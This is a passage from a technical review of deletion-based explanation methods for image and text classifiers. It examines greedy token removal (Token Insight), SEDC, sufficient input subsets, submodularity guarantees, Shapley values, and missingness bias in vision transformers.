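Li and colleagues tested their word-erasing policy on TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, location and value. For one classifier, the policy mostly erased phrases about the aspect being rated. For another, it had to erase more words and sometimes erased passages about other aspects. They attribute this difference to the quality of the classifiers. But the policy finds only approximate solutions, so a larger set could also mean that it missed a smaller one. The same doubt applies when researchers compare models by the size of their greedy removal sets.

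Because the reward depends on all the erased words together, this search can account for words that provide overlapping evidence. However, it does not rank the words by importance or record how the confidence fell as they were erased.

### Deleting until the class changes

Martens and Provost (2014) had already developed a search that removes one word after another until a document's class changes. This was the original version of SEDC, which Vermeire and Martens later adapted to images. An explanation $E$ of an input $I$ with class $c$ has to meet two conditions:

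$$C(I \setminus E) \neq c, \qquad C(I \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

where $C$ is the classifier. Deleting the whole set changes the class, but deleting only part of it does not. They call such a set irreducible.

Words are easier to delete than parts of an image. Many document classifiers receive a list of the words that occur, with a number for each. Setting a word's number to zero means that the document doesn't contain it, which is an ordinary input for the classifier. Images have no equivalent value. Vermeire and Martens note that black works badly when black is important in the picture, and that any other fixed colour has the same problem, so they suggest average colours or blurring. Token removal brings images closer to text, because a removed patch has no colour at all.

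In a photograph of a chihuahua, Vermeire and Martens's search deleted two segments near the nose by filling them with the average colour, and the prediction changed to "French bulldog". The two breeds have similar eyes, although a person might have picked the eyes as the explanation. The explanation still included the nose when the search filled segments with blur or random pixels instead.

Methods older than Token Insight already deleted parts of an input repeatedly, computed new scores after each deletion and stopped when the predicted class changed. Kang and colleagues' contribution is to apply this search to the tokens of a vision transformer.

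SEDC's history also shows that both methods can delete more than is needed to change the class. In a linear model, where each word adds a fixed amount to the score, deleting the largest contributions first always produces an irreducible set, meaning that no smaller part of it would change the class. Everything deleted before the last step was not enough to change the class, and no other smaller part of the set removes more evidence. This is not guaranteed in a neural network, because a segment deleted early may become unnecessary after later deletions. Vermeire and Martens checked the sets for 100 photographs of cats. In 96 cases the set was irreducible, and in two cases a smaller part of it was enough. The other two checks ran out of time, since a set of 23 segments has more than eight million subsets to test.

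A check that takes less computation is to put back each token in the removal set on its own, with the others still removed. If the prediction stays flipped, that token did not need to be in the set. This takes 20 forward passes for 20 tokens, but it misses cases in which the prediction stays flipped when two tokens are put back together but not when either is put back alone. Kang and colleagues do not report such a check.

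Vermeire and Martens also compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that test random combinations of missing segments. LIME fits a linear model to the results, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. For each cat photograph, they took as many top-ranked segments from each method as the SEDC explanation contained. Deleting these segments together changed the class in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. SEDC scored 100%, but the comparison favours it because it searches until the class changes. The LIME and SHAP results still show that a set of highly ranked segments often isn't necessary for the prediction.

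### The two works behind Token Insight

Kang and colleagues trace their method to two earlier works and write that both "stop after a single iteration". This is only partly accurate of each.

In *IA-RED²*, Pan, Panda and colleagues (2021) aimed to make vision transformers faster. Attention takes more computation as the sequence gets longer, so they trained a small extra module to drop patches that contribute little. The module scores each token between 0 and 1 by comparing it with a learned vector, and permanently removes tokens that score below 0.5.

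The module learns from a reward. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the reward is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\text{tokens kept}}{N}\right)^2$$

and if it makes a mistake, there is a penalty. Keeping every token therefore earns 0, and keeping half of them earns 0.75. In the image version, Pan and colleagues divide the network into three groups of four layers and place a module before each group. The model thus selects tokens three times, with new scores each time. Only the video version makes a single selection, at the input.

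The bigger difference is that IA-RED² deletes the tokens that matter least, to preserve the prediction, whereas Token Insight deletes the tokens that matter most, to change it. IA-RED² also never tests what happens when one particular token is missing. A token that it drops before the second group has already passed information to the others in the first four layers, so its influence may remain.

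Learned patch selection raised a small vision transformer's speed from about 930 to 1,360 images per second and lowered its accuracy from 79.8% to 79.1%. Dropping 30% of the patches at random, with retraining, gave 78.4%, less than a percentage point lower, which suggests that much of the image was dispensable. On video, random dropping produced fewer errors than learned selection. Pan and colleagues present their scores as explanations because the highlighted areas matched the outlines of objects better than those from five other methods, but a good match doesn't prove that the model relied on the object.

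*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) tests whether explanations of a text model's predictions are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really reaches those predictions. The test replaces words with a special mask token, which the model is first trained to handle. During this training, half of the examples in each batch are complete, and the other half have a random share of their words masked, from none to all. This addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by changing the model, whereas Token Insight leaves the model unchanged and omits the token.

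Madsen and colleagues' test masks the most important words, for example the top 10%, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this until every word is masked. Like Token Insight, it recalculates because once one word is missing, another may become more important. The phrase "a single iteration" describes the ordinary leave-one-out scores, which are one of the nine importance measures they use, but not the full procedure. Unlike Token Insight, the procedure continues after the predicted class changes, because its purpose is to compare performance with that under random masking at every stage.

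The results also provide evidence about two of Token Insight's design choices. On a dataset of film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6 for faithfulness, against 12.2 for a simple gradient method. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the sign of the leave-one-out scores, so that words against the prediction counted as much as words for it, the result fell to 16.6. This supports Token Insight's use of drops in confidence rather than changes in either direction. A beam search, which tracks several deletion orders instead of only the best one, scored 56.4 on the film reviews. On a synthetic question-answering dataset, it scored 41.1, against 40.2 for leave-one-out. Looking beyond the best single deletion therefore helped only a little. The models tested were language models trained to handle masks, so the figures may not carry over to vision transformers.

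### Deleting the least important parts first

One can also run the deletion loop in the opposite direction, removing the least informative parts first. Vermeire and Martens mention an early version by Zhou and colleagues, who greyed out the least informative segments of an image until the network misclassified it. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) generalized this approach in *What made you do this?*. They look for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of features that keep the model's confidence above a threshold $\tau$ when everything else is masked.

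The search begins with the complete input. In each round, it tries masking each remaining feature separately, then permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It continues until every feature is masked, even if the confidence falls below $\tau$ earlier, because the confidence can rise again and a much smaller sufficient set may still appear. It then restores features in the reverse of the order in which it masked them, until the confidence reaches $\tau$ again.

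After finding one set, the algorithm masks it and searches the remaining features for another, stopping when those features no longer support the decision. Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be left out of any of these sets, and that masking all the sets together always lowers the confidence below $\tau$. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, their union is therefore a necessary set, though often larger than the one greedy removal would find.

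If the model needs a head and a wing from the same bird in the earlier photograph of two goldfinches, Carter and colleagues' method returns two sets, one for each bird. Greedy token removal can flip the prediction by deleting just the two heads. This shorter answer correctly identifies parts that the model cannot lose together, but it omits the wings, which the model also needs. The sufficient sets include both the head and the wing, and show that the pattern occurs twice.

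Carter and colleagues criticise methods that search for a small set whose omission changes the decision. They argue that this search can produce adversarial artefacts, which are sets that happen to change the decision but are hard to interpret. They add that these sets depend heavily on the rest of the input, while a sufficient set supports the decision on its own. The sufficient set is only relatively independent, though, because mask values still fill the rest of the input. They mask each feature with its average value, because zeros affected the predictions more.

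Later work by Carter and colleagues on image classifiers showed that sufficient sets can be just as hard to interpret. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient set contained less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 scattered dots. Masking the other 95% raised the average confidence slightly, by 0.012 to 0.035 depending on the network design. Human participants could not make out meaningful features in the remaining pixels.

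To test whether these patterns are just a quirk of the trained networks, Carter and colleagues trained new networks using only the selected 5% of pixels. These networks classified test images reduced in the same way with little loss of accuracy. The same was true with 10% of the pixels for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical signals of the classes. They call it overinterpretation when a network relies on such signals without any meaningful feature. The evidence is strong but not conclusive. The original network chose the pixels after processing the whole image, so the pattern of kept and masked positions may itself reveal the class it predicted. A new network could learn from that pattern instead of the content of the pixels.

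Pixels selected for one network also worked poorly on others, even those with the same architecture. Many different small sets of pixels can therefore support the same label, and a search finds sets that work for a particular model.

A removal set needs the same caution. The search may have worked correctly even if the patches make no sense to a person, because the model may depend on them. When the patches neatly cover the object, the model may still be responding to a texture or a few pixels inside them rather than to the object's shape. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels always contains some local detail, so it can look meaningful even when the model uses very little of it. "The model relied on the beak" is therefore a further claim, which one could test by changing the beak's shape, colour and texture separately.

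The table compares the methods on the four choices.

| Method | What it removes | How it simulates absence | What it measures | Does it score again after deletions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | A square region | Covers it in grey | Probability of the correct class | No |
| Li and colleagues, word scores | One word | Erases it | Relative increase in loss | No |
| Li and colleagues, search | A set of words | Deletes them from the text | Whether the label changes, and the size of the set | No, it tests the whole set at once |
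| Martens and Provost | Words | Sets their values to zero | Score of the predicted class | Yes, until the class changes |
| Vermeire and Martens | Image segments | Fills them with an average colour, blur or random pixels | Score of the predicted class | Yes, until the class changes |
| Pan and colleagues | The least informative tokens | Drops them from the sequence | A learned score for each token | Three selections for images, one for video |
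| Madsen and colleagues | The most important words | Uses a mask token that the model was trained on | One of nine importance measures | Yes, after each batch of words, until all are masked |
| Carter and colleagues | The least important features | Replaces them with average values | Confidence in the decision | Yes, until all are masked |
| Kang and colleagues | The most important image tokens | Shortens the sequence | Confidence in the correct class | Yes, until the class changes |

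## What theory says about greedy choice, redundancy and smallest sets

Removing the tokens in a removal set changes the model's answer for that image, which anyone can check with one forward pass. Kang and colleagues go further. They claim that Token Insight identifies all of the critical tokens, and they conclude that they have "offered computational evidence" that the result is close to the smallest set of highly influential tokens.

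Kang and colleagues report no experiment that tests the second claim, because they never compare a removal set with the smallest possible one. They show how many tokens the search deleted for each of four models, the largest drop from any single token, the average confidence curves and example images. If the search deletes 12 tokens, you can't tell from these results whether three would have been enough. They leave theoretical bounds on the removal set's size to future work. Mathematicians proved such bounds for greedy search decades ago, but only under conditions that redundancy violates.

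### Two images where greedy search deletes too much

The table describes two invented images with three tokens each. A two-class model changes its prediction when the confidence falls below 0.5.

| Removed from first image | Confidence | Removed from second image | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.95 |
| A | 0.70 | x | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | y | 0.95 |
| C | 0.80 | z | 0.94 |
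| A and B | 0.60 | x and z | 0.94 |
| A and C | 0.60 | y and z | 0.94 |
| B and C | 0.40 | x and y | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.30 | x, y and z | 0.19 |

In the first image, greedy search deletes A first because this lowers confidence to 0.70, the lowest value any single deletion gives. Deleting either B or C next lowers it to 0.60, and the prediction flips only when both are gone. The removal set therefore has three tokens, although deleting only B and C would have flipped the prediction. The search never tests that pair because every pair it tests includes A.

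In the second image, x and y carry the same evidence, and either one alone fully supports the prediction. Removing only one of them has no effect, so the search first removes z, which has only a small effect. It then removes x and y, so it again removes three tokens when removing x and y would be enough.

The excess can be much larger. If the second image had 100 tokens like z, each worth 0.001, greedy search would delete all 100 before x or y, because a drop of 0.001 is larger than zero. It would return 102 tokens when the smallest set has two.

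### Putting tokens back

A simple repair is to put the tokens in the removal set back one at a time, removing a token again only if the prediction returns to the original class.

In the first image, the confidence is 0.40 with A back and B and C still missing, so A can stay in. Putting back either B or C as well would raise the confidence to 0.80, so both have to remain out. In the second image, z can return because the confidence is still only 0.20 without x and y. Neither x nor y can return after that. The pass therefore finds the smallest set in both images, and it would also put back all 100 weak tokens in the larger version.

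Each test of whether a removed token can be restored has to start from the current image, including any tokens already restored. Suppose a prediction depends on ten interchangeable patches and flips when any seven of them are missing. If the removed set contains eight of these patches, any one can be restored without undoing the flip, but restoring a second would undo it. Testing each token separately against the original set would wrongly mark all eight as superfluous.

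What the pass guarantees depends on whether the model's response is monotone. Let $F(S)$ be the fall in confidence when the tokens in $S$ are missing:

$$F(S) = p_c(\varnothing) - p_c(S)$$

$F$ is monotone if deleting another token never raises the confidence, that is, if $F(S \cup \{i\}) \ge F(S)$ for every set $S$ and every token $i$. (In their ImageNet study, Kang and colleagues list "monotonicity" as a property of leave-one-out scores, but they mean only that the scores put the tokens in order.)

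*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) explains why this condition matters. Its algorithm, like the put-back pass, removes features from a large set one at a time until no single feature can be removed. If the function is monotone, no group of features can be removed either, because putting back two tokens restores at least as much confidence as putting back one of them. If putting back one token undoes the flip, putting back a second cannot make the prediction flip again. The result is an irreducible set, which Bassan and colleagues call subset-minimal.

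Trained models are not monotone, since some tokens have negative drops. After the pass, a set may therefore still contain two tokens that could return together, though neither could return alone. With two classes, this can't happen in a greedy removal set of three tokens, because putting two back leaves only one missing, and the first round already tested removing each token on its own. This argument doesn't cover larger sets. Reducible sets were rare in Vermeire and Martens's cat photographs, but their search masked image segments instead of removing tokens.

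### Irreducible does not mean smallest

Even a monotone function can have irreducible sets of different sizes. For example, suppose an image has five tokens, $P_1$, $P_2$, $P_3$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and 14 small details. Each detail is spread over one P token and one Q token, and removing either token destroys it. The table shows how many details each pair of tokens shares.

| | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
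| $P_1$ | 4 | 4 |
| $P_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $P_3$ | 1 | 1 |

The confidence starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.03 for each lost detail, so the prediction flips only when all 14 are gone, at 0.48. Removing $P_1$ would destroy eight details, while removing $Q_1$ or $Q_2$ would destroy seven. Greedy search removes $P_1$, and the confidence falls to 0.66. $P_2$ would then destroy four details and each Q token only three, so the search removes $P_2$ and the confidence falls to 0.54. $P_3$ would destroy the last two details and each Q token only one, so the search removes $P_3$ and the prediction flips.

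None of the three tokens can be put back, since restoring even $P_3$ raises the confidence to 0.54. Yet removing just $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ also destroys all 14 details. The greedy set is irreducible, but it is larger than the smallest set and shares no tokens with it. This also contradicts the claim that the search finds all of the critical tokens, because $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are critical by any reasonable definition and the greedy set contains neither.

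An irreducible set is easy to find without a good search. One could remove all 196 tokens, then put them back one at a time in reading order, keeping each one in the image only if the prediction stays flipped. If the model is monotone and predicts another class when every token is removed, this would produce an irreducible set in 196 forward passes, though the set may be large.

### What it would take to find the smallest set

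The certain way to find the smallest set is to test every single token, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. An image with 196 tokens has

$$\binom{196}{5} = 2{,}289{,}653{,}184$$

different groups of five tokens. Greedy search reaches five deletions after 970 candidate evaluations, by the cost formula given earlier. For 20 deletions, the number in the polyp example, there are about $10^{27}$ groups.

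No search shortcut works for every possible function. The review *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) describes a function that has the same value for every set except one, so trying any other set gives no clue about where to find it. The equivalent here would be a model whose confidence stays at 0.95 unless five particular tokens are all missing. A real vision transformer is unlikely to behave like this, so experiments are needed to show how well greedy search works on one.

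Such experiments are practical for small sets. At a thousand forward passes per second, testing all 19,110 pairs takes 19 seconds and testing all 1,235,780 groups of three takes about 21 minutes, but testing all groups of five would take almost four weeks. For any image with a removal set of four tokens, researchers could check within half an hour whether three would have been enough. Doing this for a few dozen such images would provide the computational evidence that the Token Insight paper lacks.

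Sufficient sets offer a check that takes less computation. If the model is monotone and a few tokens are enough on their own to support the prediction, every flip set must contain at least one of them. Otherwise they would all remain in the image and the prediction would not change. So if a search finds $m$ sufficient sets that don't overlap, every flip set has at least $m$ tokens. In the second image, x alone keeps the confidence at 0.94, and so does y alone. Because these are two separate sufficient sets, one deletion can't flip the prediction, and x and y form a smallest flip set. Carter and colleagues' search for separate sufficient sets could provide these lower bounds for real images.

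### The classical guarantees for greedy search

The best-known guarantees apply to functions that are both monotone and submodular. $F$ is submodular if, whenever $S$ is a subset of $T$ and token $i$ is in neither,

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T)$$

The left side is the drop from removing $i$ when few tokens are missing, and the right side is the drop when more are missing. In a submodular function, a token's drop can shrink as other tokens are removed, but it cannot grow. Bilmes gives the example of coffee, which is worth less to someone who already has tea because the two are substitutes. Milk and coffee are complements, worth more together than separately, so they violate submodularity.

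Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher studied the best way to choose a fixed number of items, $k$. As Bilmes explains, they proved in 1978 that if $F$ is monotone and submodular and starts at zero, greedy search achieves at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible value. This fraction is 75% for two items and approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as $k$ grows. For token removal, it would mean that greedy search always achieves at least 63% of the largest confidence drop that $k$ deletions could cause.

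The proof compares the greedy set at any round with the best set of $k$ tokens. Deleting the best set's tokens as well as the greedy set would close the gap between the drops the two sets cause. By submodularity, the extra drops from adding each of these tokens to the greedy set separately sum to at least that gap, so at least one token closes at least $1/k$ of it. Greedy search picks a token at least as good, so each round shrinks the gap to at most $1 - 1/k$ of its previous size.

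Greedy search falls short of this bound on both images in the first table. In the first image, two greedy deletions lower the confidence by 0.30, which is 60% of the 0.50 drop from removing B and C and below the guaranteed 75%. In the second, greedy search achieves a drop of 0.01 out of a possible 0.75. Both functions are monotone, so they must violate submodularity. In the first image, removing B lowers the confidence by 0.10 at first but by 0.40 once C is gone. In the second, removing y has no effect at first but lowers the confidence by 0.75 once x is gone.

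Token Insight addresses a slightly different problem, because it tries to flip the prediction with few deletions instead of fixing their number in advance. Wolsey's 1982 theorem covers this problem. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) summarises the theorem as showing that the greedy solution is at most $1 + \ln Q$ times as large as the best one, where $Q$ is the total amount to cover. For one version of the problem, called set cover, no efficient algorithm can do much better unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

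The image with 14 details is a set-cover problem, and its function is monotone and submodular. With $Q = 14$, greedy search may need up to 3.6 times as many tokens as the smallest set. If the smallest set had five tokens, greedy search could select up to 18. On this image it needed 1.5 times as many as the smallest set, so the guarantee is loose even when its conditions hold.

For functions like confidence, which don't take whole-number values, the factor also depends on how the search ends. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (2022) points out that the bound gets worse when greedy search almost reaches its target one step before it stops. The search in the polyp example ended this way.

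### Why redundancy breaks the guarantees

Redundancy helps greedy search only when a method adds tokens to an image. Two tokens with the same evidence are then substitutes, which submodularity describes well. If either x or y is enough for the prediction, adding y to an image that already contains x gains nothing. When a method deletes tokens instead, removing x alone leaves the prediction intact but removing y as well destroys it, so the two deletions are complements.

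This holds in general. If the confidence is a submodular function of the tokens present, each token adds less when more of the others are there. As tokens disappear, removing any remaining token therefore lowers the confidence more. The opposite happens when the model needs several tokens together, as with the 14 details. Once half of a detail is gone, removing the other half doesn't lower the confidence further. The classical guarantees therefore suit predictions that depend on combinations of tokens and fail for predictions with redundant evidence.

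Kang and colleagues' results suggest that their colonoscopy models have spare evidence. If $F$ is submodular, the drops in a greedy search never grow from one round to the next. For example, the token removed in round five was also a candidate in round four. Removing it then would have caused at least as large a drop, and the token actually removed in round four caused a drop at least as large as that. In all four models, however, the average confidence fell moderately at first and then steeply, so at least some of the images must violate submodularity.

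Saturation can also make the curve steepen. But in the polyp image, the margin also fell more with the later deletions than with the early ones, so it is probably not submodular there either.

If each token lowered the margin by a fixed amount regardless of the others, greedy search would always find the smallest set, so its errors come entirely from interactions between tokens. It is unknown whether those interactions add one token or 50 to the set it finds in a typical photograph. Beam search gained little in Madsen and colleagues' text experiments, which gives some reason to hope the number is small. But beam search also drops deletions that look useless at first, so it has trouble with redundancy too. Activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, is a different way to handle redundancy and is discussed below with the comparative tests.

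Bassan and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee, for every neural network, a flip set within any fixed factor of the smallest one. They turn a logical formula into a network whose input is a list of ones, where removing a feature changes its value to zero. The prediction flips exactly when the resulting zeros and ones make the formula true. An efficient algorithm that always found a flip set, however large, would therefore also find values that make any such formula true, which is a well-known hard problem.

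The proof uses specially constructed networks, and the hard part is deciding whether a flip set exists at all. For a vision transformer, one forward pass with every patch removed usually answers that question. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but it doesn't show that greedy search does badly on trained image classifiers.

Bassan and colleagues also find that the problem becomes easier for a whole dataset. They consider the set of features whose replacement changes predictions with a given average probability across many inputs. This average probability is monotone, and if the features are statistically independent, it is also submodular, so Wolsey's guarantee applies. But neighbouring patches in a photograph are far from independent, and a fixed set of patch positions would not explain any one image.

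### Shapley values and the weight of a leave-one-out score

Leave-one-out scores miss redundancy because they test each token only when all the others are present. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, tests it in every possible context. Let $v(K)$ be the confidence when the model receives only the tokens in $K$. With $n$ tokens in total, which form the set $N$, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

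$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big]$$

If the tokens are added to an empty image one at a time, the Shapley value of token $i$ is the rise in confidence when that token is added, averaged over all orders.

Token $i$ arrives last in one order out of $n$. All the other tokens are then present, and the rise is exactly its leave-one-out score, $\Delta_i$. With 196 tokens, this gives the formula in Kang and colleagues' ImageNet study:

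$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{196}\,\Delta_i + \text{higher-order terms}$$

They describe the leave-one-out score as the first-order part of the Shapley value, up to scaling. The higher-order terms carry 195/196 of the weight and cover every context in which at least one other token is missing. The Shapley value equals $\Delta_i$ if the tokens don't interact, because the rise is then the same in every context. With interactions, the two can differ completely, as the earlier images show.

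| Token | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.217 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.217 |
| x | 0.00 | 0.375 |
| y | 0.00 | 0.375 |
| z | 0.01 | 0.010 |

In both images, the leave-one-out scores put the wrong token first, and the two highest Shapley values identify the smallest flip set. Shapley values won't always identify it, because they measure average contributions, not whether removing a set of tokens flips the prediction. This is consistent with Vermeire and Martens's comparison, in which SHAP failed many times to change the class. Redundancy also lowers the value of each token. If ten interchangeable patches support a prediction, each receives a tenth of the credit and may look unimportant.

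Greedy removal lies between the two kinds of score. Its drops add up to the total fall in confidence, as Shapley values do when every token is included, but they come from one order of removal instead of an average over all orders. Computing an exact Shapley value would require the confidence for all $2^{196}$ (about $10^{59}$) sets of tokens, so Covert, Kim and Lee trained a network to estimate these values. The argument for greedy selection in MoXI, another method for image tokens, comes from game theory, and the comparative tests below include MoXI.

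### Ties and several correct answers

In the second image, x and y tie in the second round. Whichever token the program deletes first gets a drop of 0, and the other gets 0.75. The removal set is the same either way, but a heat map of the drops would show only one of two equally important tokens.

Ties can also change the set itself. Suppose the second image has 50 blank background tokens that don't affect the model. After z is gone, they tie with x and y at a drop of zero. A program that takes the first token on its list might delete all 50 before it reaches x or y, and one that chooses at random would delete about 17 on average. The put-back pass would return every blank token to the image, so it is worth running even when the removal set looks plausible.

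But no repair can make the answer unique. In the example with ten interchangeable patches, the seven deletions can be chosen in 120 ways, and all the resulting sets are irreducible and equally small. No patch belongs to every set. The search returns seven patches and leaves out three that are just as important, and a tiny numerical difference could decide which ones. Bassan and colleagues show that the number of irreducible explanations can grow almost as fast as $2^n$. They prove this for sufficient sets, using a function that depends on a simple majority of its features, but the same count applies to flip sets. If a model needs any 11 of 21 patches to keep its prediction, there are 352,716 smallest flip sets.

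Running the search several times with random tie-breaking would reveal some of this variation, though near-ties would also need a little random noise added to the scores. Tokens that appear in every run deserve more confidence than tokens that appear in only some.

One extra forward pass can show whether there is a flip set that shares no tokens with the removal set. The model is run with every patch token outside the removal set deleted. If it no longer predicts the original class, the deleted tokens are also a flip set, and the put-back pass can reduce them to a second explanation. In the image with 14 details, this test finds $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. If the model still predicts the original class, the removal set is sufficient as well as necessary. For a monotone model, every other flip set must then share at least one token with it.

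## Controlled experiments on whether removing a token is neutral

If removing the beak patch lowers the model's confidence in "goldfinch" from 0.90 to 0.84, greedy token removal attributes the whole 0.06 drop to the beak. This assumes that removal is neutral, meaning it takes away what the patch showed and changes nothing else. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody knows how confident the model should be about a goldfinch with no visible beak. Instead, they look for side effects that neutral removal shouldn't have. If deleting empty sky changes the prediction, or if deleting patches makes the model assign photographs of many different things to the same class, the deletion itself is affecting the model.

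### Black patches and missing tokens on ImageNet

Much of the case for token removal rests on experiments by Jain and colleagues. They compared two vision transformers with two convolutional networks on 10,000 images, taking every fifth image from the ImageNet validation set. They paired ViT-T (5 million parameters) with ResNet-18 (12 million), and ViT-S (22 million) with ResNet-50 (26 million). The standard versions of all four were trained on images with nothing removed.

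Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels for the ResNets and removed the matching tokens for the transformers. They removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They took the salience order for every network from a ResNet-50 heat map, so all the networks lost the same patches at the same point.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are about equally common in the validation set, so a good model's predictions spread over them almost evenly. Entropy measures this spread:

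$$H = -\sum_c f_c \log_2 f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the share of images that the model assigns to class $c$. A perfectly even spread over 1,000 classes gives 9.97 bits, and an even spread over only 30 classes gives 4.91. With a random half of each image black, the ResNet-50's predictions piled up in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and the entropy fell severely. Those classes have more in common with a pattern of black squares than with the photographs. ViT-S, with half of its tokens missing, kept a nearly even spread.

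High entropy alone would be weak evidence, because a model that guessed at random after each deletion would also have close to the maximum entropy. Jain and colleagues therefore counted how often the predicted class changed. The ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused the changes. ViT-S kept most of its predictions with large parts of the image missing.

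They also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to score how similar the new classes were to the original ones. "Flatworm", for example, is much closer to "sea slug" than to "crossword puzzle". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones, while those of ViT-S were still related. For one photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S either stayed with "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

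The ViT in this comparison differs from the ResNet in both its architecture and how its patches are removed. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separate the two effects by also testing ViT-S with patches painted black. With either method, ViT-S did much better than the ResNet on all three measures, and removing tokens did better than painting patches black. Removing tokens therefore helps, but by less than the gap between the ResNet and the ViT suggests.

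With the ResNet, filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still contains some of its content. Jain and colleagues could roughly make out an image's class even when the whole image was blurred.

They repeated the test with photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset that marks the position of each object. In 21,634 images that contained people, they deleted the people and checked whether the models still listed the same other objects. The ViT's lists changed less than the ResNet's. But an unchanged list isn't always the right result, because if a model uses a person as evidence for a tennis racket, removing the person should lower its confidence that a racket is present.

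### Retraining with half the patches missing

This problem affects all the tests so far. Some predictions should change when half the image is gone, so a prediction that survives deletion is not necessarily a sign of good behaviour. A fairer reference is a model trained on incomplete images. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S with a random half of the patches missing, blacking out the patches for the ResNet and removing the tokens for the ViT.

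The retrained ResNet kept its predictions for much longer than the original, so the original's predictions changed quickly largely because it had not been trained on images with black squares. The retrained ViT-S behaved much like the standard one. Jain and colleagues conclude that researchers can delete a vision transformer's tokens without retraining it first.

This is the best evidence in the paper, but it isn't precise enough for greedy removal. Two models can keep the same share of their predictions while differing in which ones they keep and how confident they are. Greedy removal often depends on differences of less than 0.01 in how much removing each token lowers the model's confidence, and counting changed classes can't detect errors that small.

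### Consistent explanations can still be wrong

Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, using 1,000 random combinations of missing patches per image and eight fill colours. They compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches two lists share divided by the number of distinct patches across both. Two lists of ten that share five patches score 5/15, or 0.33. For the ResNet-50, the lists for different colours were barely more similar than random lists would be.

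For ViT-S with removed tokens, agreement across the eight fill colours was perfect. Jain and colleagues say that this holds by construction. The fill colour never enters the computation, so all eight runs are the same experiment. Token removal spares the user an arbitrary choice of colour, but this agreement is not evidence that the ranking is correct, because a method that always ranked the top-left corner first would also agree perfectly across colours.

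In their other LIME test, which could have failed, they deleted the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. For each network they compared four rankings: its own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On ViT-S, the model's own ranking changed the most predictions, followed by the copy's, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one changed few. After the ResNet was retrained with black patches, the test separated good rankings from bad on it too.

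Deleting random tokens from ViT-S does little harm, while deleting tokens that LIME selected for that model does a lot. But LIME selected those tokens by removing tokens, and the test removed them again. If removing a particular token harmed the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to its patch, LIME would rank that token highly and the test would confirm the ranking.

### When masking turns "tumor" into "healthy"

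Masking can bias predictions on medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a ViT-B/16 correctly labels "tumor". The model keeps that label when some of the relevant patches are visible, but predicts "healthy" when they black out irrelevant patches, although the tumor is still in view. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they spared the central patches, where a tumor was most likely.

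They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after deletion. If $f_c$ is the share of complete images assigned to class $c$, and $g_c$ is the share after random deletions, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c g_c \log \frac{g_c}{f_c}$$

The bias is zero when the model predicts each class equally often before and after masking. Suppose a model labels half of the scans "tumor" and, after masking, only a fifth of them. The bias is then $0.2 \log 0.4 + 0.8 \log 1.6 = 0.19$. The measure misses changes that cancel out, so it stays at zero if as many predictions change from "tumor" to "healthy" as in the other direction. It also counts some changes that should happen, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer when masking covers the tumor.

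Their correction, MCal, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output. It takes the logits $z$ for an incomplete image and replaces them with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fitted on pairs of complete and incomplete images, so that the corrected prediction for the incomplete image matches the original prediction for the complete one. With $m$ classes, $W$ and $b$ contain $m^2 + m$ numbers in total, or 20 for the four classes in the brain scans. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Because the bias grows with the share of missing patches, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share.

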